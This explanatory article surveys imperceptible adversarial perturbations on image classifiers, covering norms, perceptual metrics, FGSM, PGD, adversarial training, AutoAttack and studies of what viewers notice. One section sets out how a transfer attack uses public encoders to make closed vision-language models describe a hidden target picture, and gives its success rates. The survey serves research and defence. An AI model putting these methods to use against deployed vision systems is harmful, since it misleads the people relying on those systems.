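# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations in images, text and autonomous driving

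## What an adversarial perturbation is and how an attack is specified

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that is chosen to make the model err and that people do not notice or do not think important. The altered input, which a person judges as before but the model gets wrong, is called an adversarial example. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a typical case in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision. The image-recognition network VGG-19 identified a photograph of a robin with 98.23 per cent confidence. When each pixel was changed by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, which they call imperceptible, the network named a different category. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, catalogues similar attacks on models that process speech, video, text and computer programs, and some that work on physical objects such as road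 signs.

The idea is older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable. The filters they studied were linear. They gave each word a weight and added the weights up, so a spammer could misspell the incriminating words and add some innocent ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts how researchers then hoped that nonlinear models would resist such attacks, until two groups independently found in 2013 that these models could be fooled too. Biggio's group came from computer security and wanted to know how an attacker might evade a malware detector. The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they looked for the smallest change to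 an image that would alter the label a network gave it. The changes they found were almost invisible, though they had expected changes to the background or the object's shape. They named the resulting images "adversarial examples". How general the weakness is remains an open question in theory, and the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives one recent answer.

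### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. A typical network computes a score for every label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The label with the highest probability is f(x).

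The loss, L(x, y), measures how badly the classifier does on x when the correct label is y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. If that probability is 0.98, the loss is about 0.02, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to lower the loss over many examples. The training algorithm uses the gradient to set the direction of each adjustment. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter changes.

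The gradient of the loss can also be computed with respect to the input x, with the parameters held fixed. It then gives the effect on the loss of a slight change to each pixel value. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel value's change multiplied by its gradient. An attacker who can compute this gradient can change every pixel value in the direction that increases the loss, which is how the usual attacks on photographs work.

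Random changes do far less damage than perturbations computed for the network under attack. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Computed perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Random testing therefore reveals little about the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure.

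### The general problem

Write δ for the perturbation and S(x) for the allowed set, which contains every perturbation that the rules of the attack permit for the input x. In an untargeted attack any error will do, and the attacker looks for

δ in S(x) such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and looks for

δ in S(x) such that f(x + δ) = t.

For images, the plus sign in x + δ means pixel-by-pixel addition. Text is made of discrete units, so for text x + δ stands for an edited sentence.

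Researchers turn this into a calculation in two main ways. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the size of δ, on condition that the label became t and every pixel kept a valid value. The alternative is to fix the size in advance and make the loss as large as possible within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S(x).

Biggio and Roli accept the size of the smallest successful perturbation as a measure of how sensitive a model is, but think it a poor guide to security, because an attacker allowed to make larger changes has no reason to stop at the minimum. They recommend gradually raising the limit on perturbation size and plotting how accuracy falls.

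The formula still leaves most of an attack unspecified. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Biggio and Roli add the attacker's strategy. Dividing capability into kind and amount gives an attack setting five parts: what the attacker may change, how much, what the attacker knows, how the attacker finds the perturbation, and what counts as success. Results from different settings do not contradict each other. For example, if a defence's designers claim that it resists perturbations of one type and size, an attack that uses another type may be useful to know about, but it does not refute their claim.

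### What the attacker may change, and how much

Most work on images assumes that the attacker edits pixel values directly. Someone who wants to fool a camera must instead alter the object or the light falling on it. A malware writer can change the code freely as long as the program still does its damage. Attackers also have different starting points. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that in studies of defences the attacker usually starts with a random image from the test data, whereas a spammer can write a message from scratch.

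The budget, ε, is the largest permitted size of the perturbation, and size needs a definition. Three are standard, all of them norms, that is, rules for turning a list of changes into a single number:

- The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels differ, however much each has changed.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the square root.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value.

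An ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels lets the attacker change every pixel in the image by up to 8 levels out of 255 in each colour channel.

Researchers also borrow measures from image processing. The oldest in common use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which engineers apply to compressed pictures. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, and expresses it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

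PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a closer match. Changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives a mean squared error of 64 and a PSNR of about 30.1 decibels, while changing every value by 1 level gives a mean squared error of 1 and a PSNR of about 48.1 decibels. The table gives both measures for these two cases in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, and for a third case in which one pixel turns from black to white.

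| Change to the photograph | ℓ0 (pixels) | ℓ2 (levels) | ℓ∞ (levels) | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 | 50,176 | 3,104 | 8 | 30.1 |
| Every value moves by 1 | 50,176 | 388 | 1 | 48.1 |
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 442 | 255 | 47.0 |

The last two rows have nearly the same PSNR and ℓ2 norm, but a white dot on a dark background is easy to spot and a shift of one level is not. These measures also do not depend on how the changes are arranged, so brightening a whole photograph by 8 levels gives the same values as a fine speckle of plus and minus 8. Conversely, Gilmer and colleagues note that hardly anyone would notice an image shifted sideways by one pixel, although for most images this change is large in any of these norms.

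Two later measures are meant to match human vision more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM), from *Image quality assessment* (2004), is based on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extracting structure from a scene. SSIM compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images, and identical images score 1. It does distinguish the two 8-level changes above, because even brightening doesn't change contrast or structure.

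Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images using a neural network's internal activations. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it, LPIPS passes both images through a trained classifier and records the activations at several layers. It then weights the activations, takes the difference between the two images at each layer, averages over the picture and adds up the results across layers. A low score means the images are alike. The weights come from human judgements of similarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) reports that such network features matched those judgements much better than PSNR and SSIM did.

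It is awkward to use a network to certify that a perturbation aimed at networks is invisible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already objected that distance between network features cannot track perception properly if the network assigns two images that look identical to different classes. Features may still follow human judgement well on blur or compression and badly on changes designed to disturb them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no distance measure perfectly captures how humans judge similarity, and use the three norms because earlier work did.

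### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. Researchers make this strong assumption to test the worst case. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands attackers who know less, but a model that withstands those attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

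In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's parameters. One approach is to send the model inputs and observe its outputs. If the model returns a confidence score for each label, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change when the input changes slightly. If it returns only the final label, the search is harder, and the attacker typically searches along the boundary between one label and another. In both cases the main burden is the number of queries, which according to NIST is typically under 1,000 for recent methods.

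In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the resulting example on the real target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes, though how often varies widely with the pair of models. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for each of six simple models and tested them on the other five, whose error rates ranged from 2 to 87 per cent.

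Gray-box attacks fall between the two extremes, with the attacker knowing, for example, the network's design but not its parameters. A black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli observe that someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and its training data are pictures of animals.

### How the attacker searches, and what counts as success

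For a large network, finding the worst perturbation in S(x) is usually intractable, so every published result depends partly on the search method. The standard example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. In initial tests, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then designed three better search methods and defeated the defence on every image they tried.

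Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is only an upper estimate, because a better attack may lower it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a useful warning sign. If a model seems to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, the white-box search has probably got stuck, since an attacker with more knowledge can always do what one with less knowledge does. The description of an attack should also include computing effort, which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists with knowledge and budget among an attacker's capabilities.

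The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that cause the intended error, and it depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and an attack makes it fail on 60 of those 90. Robust accuracy is then 30 per cent. The success rate is 67 per cent if one counts only the photographs the model originally classified correctly, and 70 per cent if one counts all 100 and credits the attack with the ten existing errors. For targeted attacks, the rate also depends on the target label, since some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest target, the hardest and one picked at random. In a vehicle, success may mean fooling one component, such as the sign classifier, or changing what the whole car does, and fooling a component does not guarantee a change in the car's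 behaviour.

### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

The general formula has no term for human judgement, so the allowed set has to stand in for it. Authors use "imperceptible" to refer to at least four different judgements.

The strictest requirement is that the change be *undetectable*, meaning that people cannot tell the altered input from an unaltered one. For example, people cannot distinguish a photograph from a copy that is a single brightness level lighter throughout. Carlini and Wagner made a large image classifier fail with similarly small changes, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. For larger changes, whether people notice depends on the viewing conditions, because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, people find more differences when they have time to look and a reason to.

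An *inconspicuous* change is one that people can see but take for something ordinary, such as a half-peeled sticker on a lamp post. NIST allows for this sense when it describes objects that are "imperceptible or innocuous" to humans.

A change is *meaning-preserving* if people give the altered input the same label or sense as the original, even if they notice the change immediately. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of pirated boxing broadcasts, which pirates crop or re-film from a television screen to get past copyright filters. Viewers can see that the picture is worse, but it still shows the same match.

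Finally, a change may lie *outside human perception*, in a signal that people do not sense, such as the infrared light a television receives from its remote control.

Each meaning of "imperceptible" needs a different test. To test whether a change is undetectable, researchers show people both versions and ask them to tell the two apart. An inconspicuous change must not look odd, and a meaning-preserving one must not alter what the input shows or says. For a signal outside human perception, researchers need to check whether people can sense the signal and whether they can see the equipment that produces it. Small norms and high PSNR are mainly relevant to whether a change is undetectable. A black sticker on a white road sign can change pixel values by 255 levels, far beyond the ℓ∞ budgets common for photographs, and drivers may still pay it no attention.

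## Photographs altered by a few brightness levels

Photographs are the oldest case and the one researchers have studied most closely. The attacker edits pixel values directly and may change every pixel, but each only slightly. Most of these attacks are white-box, and they succeed when the model assigns a wrong label. The change is meant to be undetectable, but researchers have usually relied on limiting its size and have seldom tested whether viewers notice it.

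### The first adversarial photographs

Szegedy and colleagues worked with AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took pictures that AlexNet classified correctly, including one of a school bus, and searched for the smallest change that would make it label them "ostrich". The altered bus still looks like a bus to a person, and Goodfellow and colleagues later described such differences as indistinguishable to the human eye.

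The search combined two aims in one quantity:

c × (size of δ) + L(x + δ, t).

Here t is the target label, "ostrich", and c is a positive number that sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that estimates how a function curves from recent gradients, to lower this quantity while keeping every pixel value valid. They then adjusted c to find the smallest perturbation that still produced the target label. Each picture required its own optimisation, so large experiments took a lot of computation.

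They also split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained networks on each half. Some of the images altered to fool a network trained on one half also fooled a network trained on the other. The perturbations therefore did not depend only on the quirks of one training set.

### One step along the gradient

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the long search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. Its derivation takes only a few lines. Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the n pixel values. For a small perturbation, the loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

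L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to +ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|, and no permitted change can make it larger. The best perturbation for the linearised loss is therefore

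δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x),

and it raises that loss by ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

The method uses only the sign of each gᵢ, so a pixel value with almost no influence on the loss changes by as much as the most influential one. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, so moving the other values equally far doesn't increase it. With an ℓ2 budget, every change counts toward the limit, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

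Consider a classifier for images of three pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the pixels by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For a cat picture with pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the score is

2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.1.

The attacker has a budget of 0.02, about 5 levels out of 255, and wants a lower score. That means darkening the first and third pixels, whose weights are positive, and brightening the second. The new picture is (0.48, 0.42, 0.28), and its score is

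2 × 0.48 − 3 × 0.42 + 1 × 0.28 = −0.02.

The score has dropped by 0.02 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.12, and the label is now "dog". Of the eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by 0.02, only this one changes the label, so choosing directions at random would succeed one time in eight. In a photograph the sum has 150,528 terms, and the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then applied the method with a limit of one brightness level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The robin photograph from Guo and colleagues, which VGG-19 misclassified, was altered by the same method with a limit of 4 levels.

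The method is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent under attack. A small neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. In these digit experiments, each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, or about 64 levels. People can easily see such a change but can still read the digits, so these examples are meaning-preserving but not undetectable.

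### Many small steps

A deep network's loss is not a straight line. The gradient at the original picture describes the loss only nearby, and it changes as the pixels move. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many short steps and computes a new gradient at each one. It became the standard white-box attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it in detail. It works as follows:

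1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture, and move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one round is

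xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₖ)),

where Π stands for the projection. The word "descent" is a convention from optimisation, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the step is 2 levels, and a pixel's original value is 100, so it may range from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 103. If the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If changes to other pixels later reverse the sign of its gradient, the value moves back down. The one-step method would have moved the value directly to 108 and left it there.

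PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, a perturbation whose loss no small change can raise even though another allowed perturbation has a higher loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there might be rare perturbations with much higher losses that such attacks do not find.

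### Training against the attack

When harmful perturbations take little computation, the person training a network can generate them too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits and their fast-gradient-sign versions, weighting the two equally and recomputing the altered versions as the network changed. The error rate on such altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still got 86 to 90 per cent of the adversarial examples wrong.

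This success was partly an artefact of the weak attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way adapt to the narrow range of pictures that a single step produces and have no resistance to PGD. They stated the aim of training more generally, as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the average is over pictures x with their correct labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss for this picture and this network. The outer minimum is training, which chooses parameters that keep the average of these highest losses low. Ordinary training has no inner maximum, so it minimizes the loss only on unaltered pictures.

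In practice the two parts alternate. For each batch of training pictures, PGD computes perturbations against the current network, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, but Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the worst perturbation can still be used to lower the worst-case loss. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

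If adversarial training makes the inner maximum low enough for a given picture, no perturbation in the allowed set can change its label, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. This guarantee does not cover larger perturbations or other kinds of change. PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and gave every picture the same label, so Mądry and colleagues used a network ten times wider than the usual design. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The wide network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained network against several attacks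 with a budget of 8 levels.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | The network's parameters | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network's parameters | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network's parameters | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred | A separately trained copy of the robust network | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

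Every attack has the same budget, yet the network's accuracy ranges from 45.8 to 86.0 per cent depending on which one is used. Testing with only the weakest attack would have made the network seem almost invulnerable.

### Why many defences failed under stronger attacks

After 2017, researchers published dozens of defences with high reported robust accuracy, but other researchers soon broke many of them. Designers usually tested their own defences, mostly with PGD or a weaker attack, and a poorly tuned attack can make a vulnerable network look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, to remove the need for tuning. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

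Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. Each starts with steps of twice the budget, which are large enough to cross the whole allowed set. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point found if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. With a fixed step, the loss tends to level off after a few rounds, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

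The two versions differ in the loss they maximise. One uses the ordinary loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. A defence can weaken attacks that use this loss, even by accident, by making the network's scores larger. Suppose that a network gives three labels the scores 10, 6 and 2. The first label then has a probability of about 0.98. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes none of the network's decisions, but it brings this probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, which leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow.

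Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, "logits" being the usual name for the raw scores:

−(correct label's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The new loss is −4/8, or −0.5, for the scores 10, 6 and 2, and it is still −0.5 when they are multiplied by ten to give 100, 60 and 20. The choice of loss can greatly affect how well an attack works. A CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues designed in 2019 classified 81.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79.7 per cent under the version of PGD with the ordinary loss, and to 41.2 per cent under the version with the new loss.

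The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, judging by the network's scores, for up to 5,000 queries. It can therefore test defences that hide their gradients without removing the adversarial examples. On a 2020 network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB left accuracy at the unattacked level of 79.3 per cent, PGD with the ordinary loss lowered it to 40.0 per cent, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.4. The black-box attack beat the white-box ones, which suggests that misleading gradients had held those back. The designers had reported 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack, and the four attacks together left 18.5.

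Some defences add randomness, so the same picture can get different answers on different runs, and a single gradient is unreliable. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step to find a direction that worked on most runs. This again brought accuracy below the reported figure for every randomised defence they tried.

They tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64 per cent to zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0 to 44.0 per cent, and several later defences that had been reported as more robust turned out to be weaker. The most robust networks in the comparison all used some form of adversarial training.

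Croce and Hein note that some of the papers with inflated figures had tried to follow the evaluation advice published by Carlini and others. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, also allows for stronger attacks by listing each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its lowest accuracy under any known attack. It covered more than 120 networks by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

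### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The most common test in the field is CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and each can change by any whole number of levels from −8 to +8. This allows up to 17³⁰⁷² perturbations, a number with about 3,780 digits. Checking them all is impossible, so published figures depend on AutoAttack or a similar attack.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested an ordinary network of a widely used design. The network classified 94.78 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0 per cent because AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for every picture.

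Adversarial training has raised that figure slowly. Measured with AutoAttack, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44 per cent. Carmon and colleagues reached 59.5 per cent in 2019 with extra training data, and by 2023 the best result was about 71 per cent. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent with a network trained on 300 million computer-generated pictures. That network still fails on about one picture in four, in a task with ten classes and tiny images where the best ordinary networks are close to 100 per cent correct on unaltered pictures. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still judged neural networks far less robust than human vision.

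Networks that classify full-size photographs are harder to defend. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 2019 against changes of up to 4 brightness levels, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. It classified 63.4 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly and 27.6 per cent under attack.

### Transfer to closed vision-language models

Many people now use image recognition through vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. The leading ones are closed, meaning only the developer has the parameters, so an outsider can't compute a gradient. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a transfer attack, M-Attack-V2, against six of them.

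The attack relies on four publicly available image encoders, of a type called CLIP, as substitutes for the closed model. An encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. The researchers start with a source picture and an unrelated target picture. They use the encoders' gradients to alter the source within the budget until its embedding resembles the target's. They then ask the closed model to describe the altered picture. If the closed model responds to the same features as the substitutes, it describes the target, even though a person sees the source.

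The earlier version, M-Attack, compared randomly cropped parts of the two pictures instead of the whole pictures. Zhao and colleagues found that this made the search erratic. The gradients from two overlapping crops were almost unrelated, because these encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches and even a slight shift changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops at each step and steers the search towards a few pictures similar to the target as well as the target.

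The table shows how often the attack succeeded at each budget. The main test used 100 pairs of source and target pictures, and a larger test used 1,000. The larger test and the tests with smaller budgets left out Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Model | M-Attack, 16 levels | M-Attack-V2, 4 levels | M-Attack-V2, 8 levels | M-Attack-V2, 16 levels | M-Attack-V2, 16 levels, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
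| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 13% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 20% | 51% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 19% | 49% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | – | – | 97% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 57% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 20% | 69% | 95% | 88% |

These percentages are not comparable with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack is targeted, which is harder than causing any error, but its main budget of 16 levels is twice the one used on CIFAR-10. Some people may notice a change of that size, although viewers in a small study by Zhao and colleagues took most of the altered pictures to be clean. At 4 levels, the attack succeeded at most 20% of the time on the three GPT-6 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but more than half the time on Grok 4.7.

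The success rates also depend on how success is measured. GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the models under attack, scored how closely each answer matched the target picture, and Zhao and colleagues counted any score above a fairly low threshold as a success. They also compared the answers with keywords that people had written for each target. For GPT-6 Astra, 69 per cent of answers contained at least a quarter of the keywords, but only 20 per cent contained all of them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 99 and 48 per cent. The attack therefore often conveys only part of the target scene. The results also vary between experiments. With 100 pairs and a budget of 16 levels, the success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 76 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another, so the 1,000-pair figures are safer to rely on.

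Some newer models are harder to fool than their predecessors, but others are easier. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99 per cent of pairs against GPT-4o and 100 per cent against GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, but its rates on the GPT-6 models were much lower. Its success rate rose from 67 per cent on Claude 3.7 to 97 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Reasoning about the picture gave little protection. OpenAI's o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area and described it as uncertain, but its final answer still followed the target, and the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

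Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning the pictures before the model receives them, both on older models. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, made little difference for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 but lowered the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 97 to 82 per cent. The other method, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and uses a generative model to remove it, along with much of the perturbation. At a mild setting, the attack still succeeded on 72 per cent of pairs against GPT-4o, 56 per cent against Gemini 2.5 and 20 per cent against Claude 3.7. A stronger setting reduced all three rates to 8 per cent or less, but at that strength the generative model is close to producing a new picture.

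## What people see in attacked photographs

A limit of 8 or 16 brightness levels restricts how much an attack can change the numbers in an image file. Whether people notice a change of that size also depends on the screen, the viewing distance and the rest of the picture, so some researchers have shown people attacked photographs and asked what they see.

### The limits of sight

Vision scientists call the smallest change that a person can reliably detect the just-noticeable difference. Detection fades gradually, so they set a conventional cut-off, such as answering correctly 75 per cent of the time when guessing would give 50. For large patches of light, the just-noticeable difference is roughly a fixed fraction of the existing brightness, about 1 or 2 per cent in good conditions. An ordinary monitor's light output rises with roughly the 2.2th power of the pixel value. At level 128, near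 the middle of the range, one extra level adds about 1.7 per cent to the light, which is close to the threshold. Eight extra levels add about 14 per cent, which people can easily see when two large patches are side by side.

Adversarial perturbations usually vary from pixel to pixel, and people see fine patterns less well than coarser ones. Contrast sensitivity is a measure of how faint a striped pattern can be before a person stops seeing it. It depends on the pattern's spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. At a viewing distance of 57 centimetres, one degree covers one centimetre. People are most sensitive at about 2 to 5 cycles per degree, where they can see stripes with a contrast below 1 per cent. They need much more contrast to see finer stripes, and they cannot see stripes beyond 50 or 60 cycles per degree. Sensitivity also falls for very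 broad, gradual changes.

Suppose a monitor has 40 pixels per centimetre and the viewer sits 57 centimetres away. A perturbation that alternates from one pixel to the next then has 20 cycles per degree, well above the range where human vision is most sensitive. If the viewer enlarges the picture tenfold, the same perturbation has 2 cycles per degree and is much easier to see. This matters for tiny images such as those in CIFAR-10, which are hard to examine without enlarging.

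The rest of the picture can also hide a change, an effect called masking. Speckle that stands out against a clear sky may disappear in grass or gravel. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, built masking into an attack that changes only one square patch of a photograph. They estimate how sensitive viewers are at each pixel by

sensitivity = 1 / (σ + λ),

where σ reflects how much neighbouring pixels vary and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If σ is three times as large in gravel as in sky, a change to the gravel counts about a third as much. Dutta and Zhang measure the variation horizontally and vertically and use the smaller value. A straight horizontal or vertical edge varies in only one direction, so it still counts as sensitive, which fits the finding that people notice changes along edges. The attack looks for a place where the network is easy to influence and viewers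 are insensitive. It also changes the three colour channels of each pixel by equal amounts to preserve the base colour.

These limits complicate comparisons between people and networks, because a network receives the exact pixel values while a person sees the image through a screen and an eye. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that people may be unaffected by the panda-to-gibbon perturbation because their eyes cannot resolve it. In that case, the example is weak evidence of how people recognise animals.

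### How often viewers spot the changes

The largest of the detection studies is in Redgrave and Czajka's *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, one at a time. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and in four attacked copies with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. After seeing examples of unaltered, barely altered and heavily altered pictures, participants had to say whether each of the 50 was altered.

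People almost always missed changes of 1 level and still did poorly at 2. They spotted most of the pictures altered by 4 levels and over 80 per cent of those altered by 8. Four out of five pictures in the survey were altered, so anyone inclined to answer "altered" would have scored well. But that inclination cannot explain why detection rose between 1 level and 8, because participants did not know the size of the change they were looking for.

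Networks failed at perturbations much smaller than those people noticed. The table shows how accurately a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, identified 200 bird species under AutoAttack after four kinds of training.

| Training | Unaltered | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.15% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
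| SIP-AT, birds outlined by people | 52.3% | 42.7% | 33.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| SIP-AT, regions chosen by a network | 57.2% | 44.0% | 31.7% | 13.7% | 1.6% |

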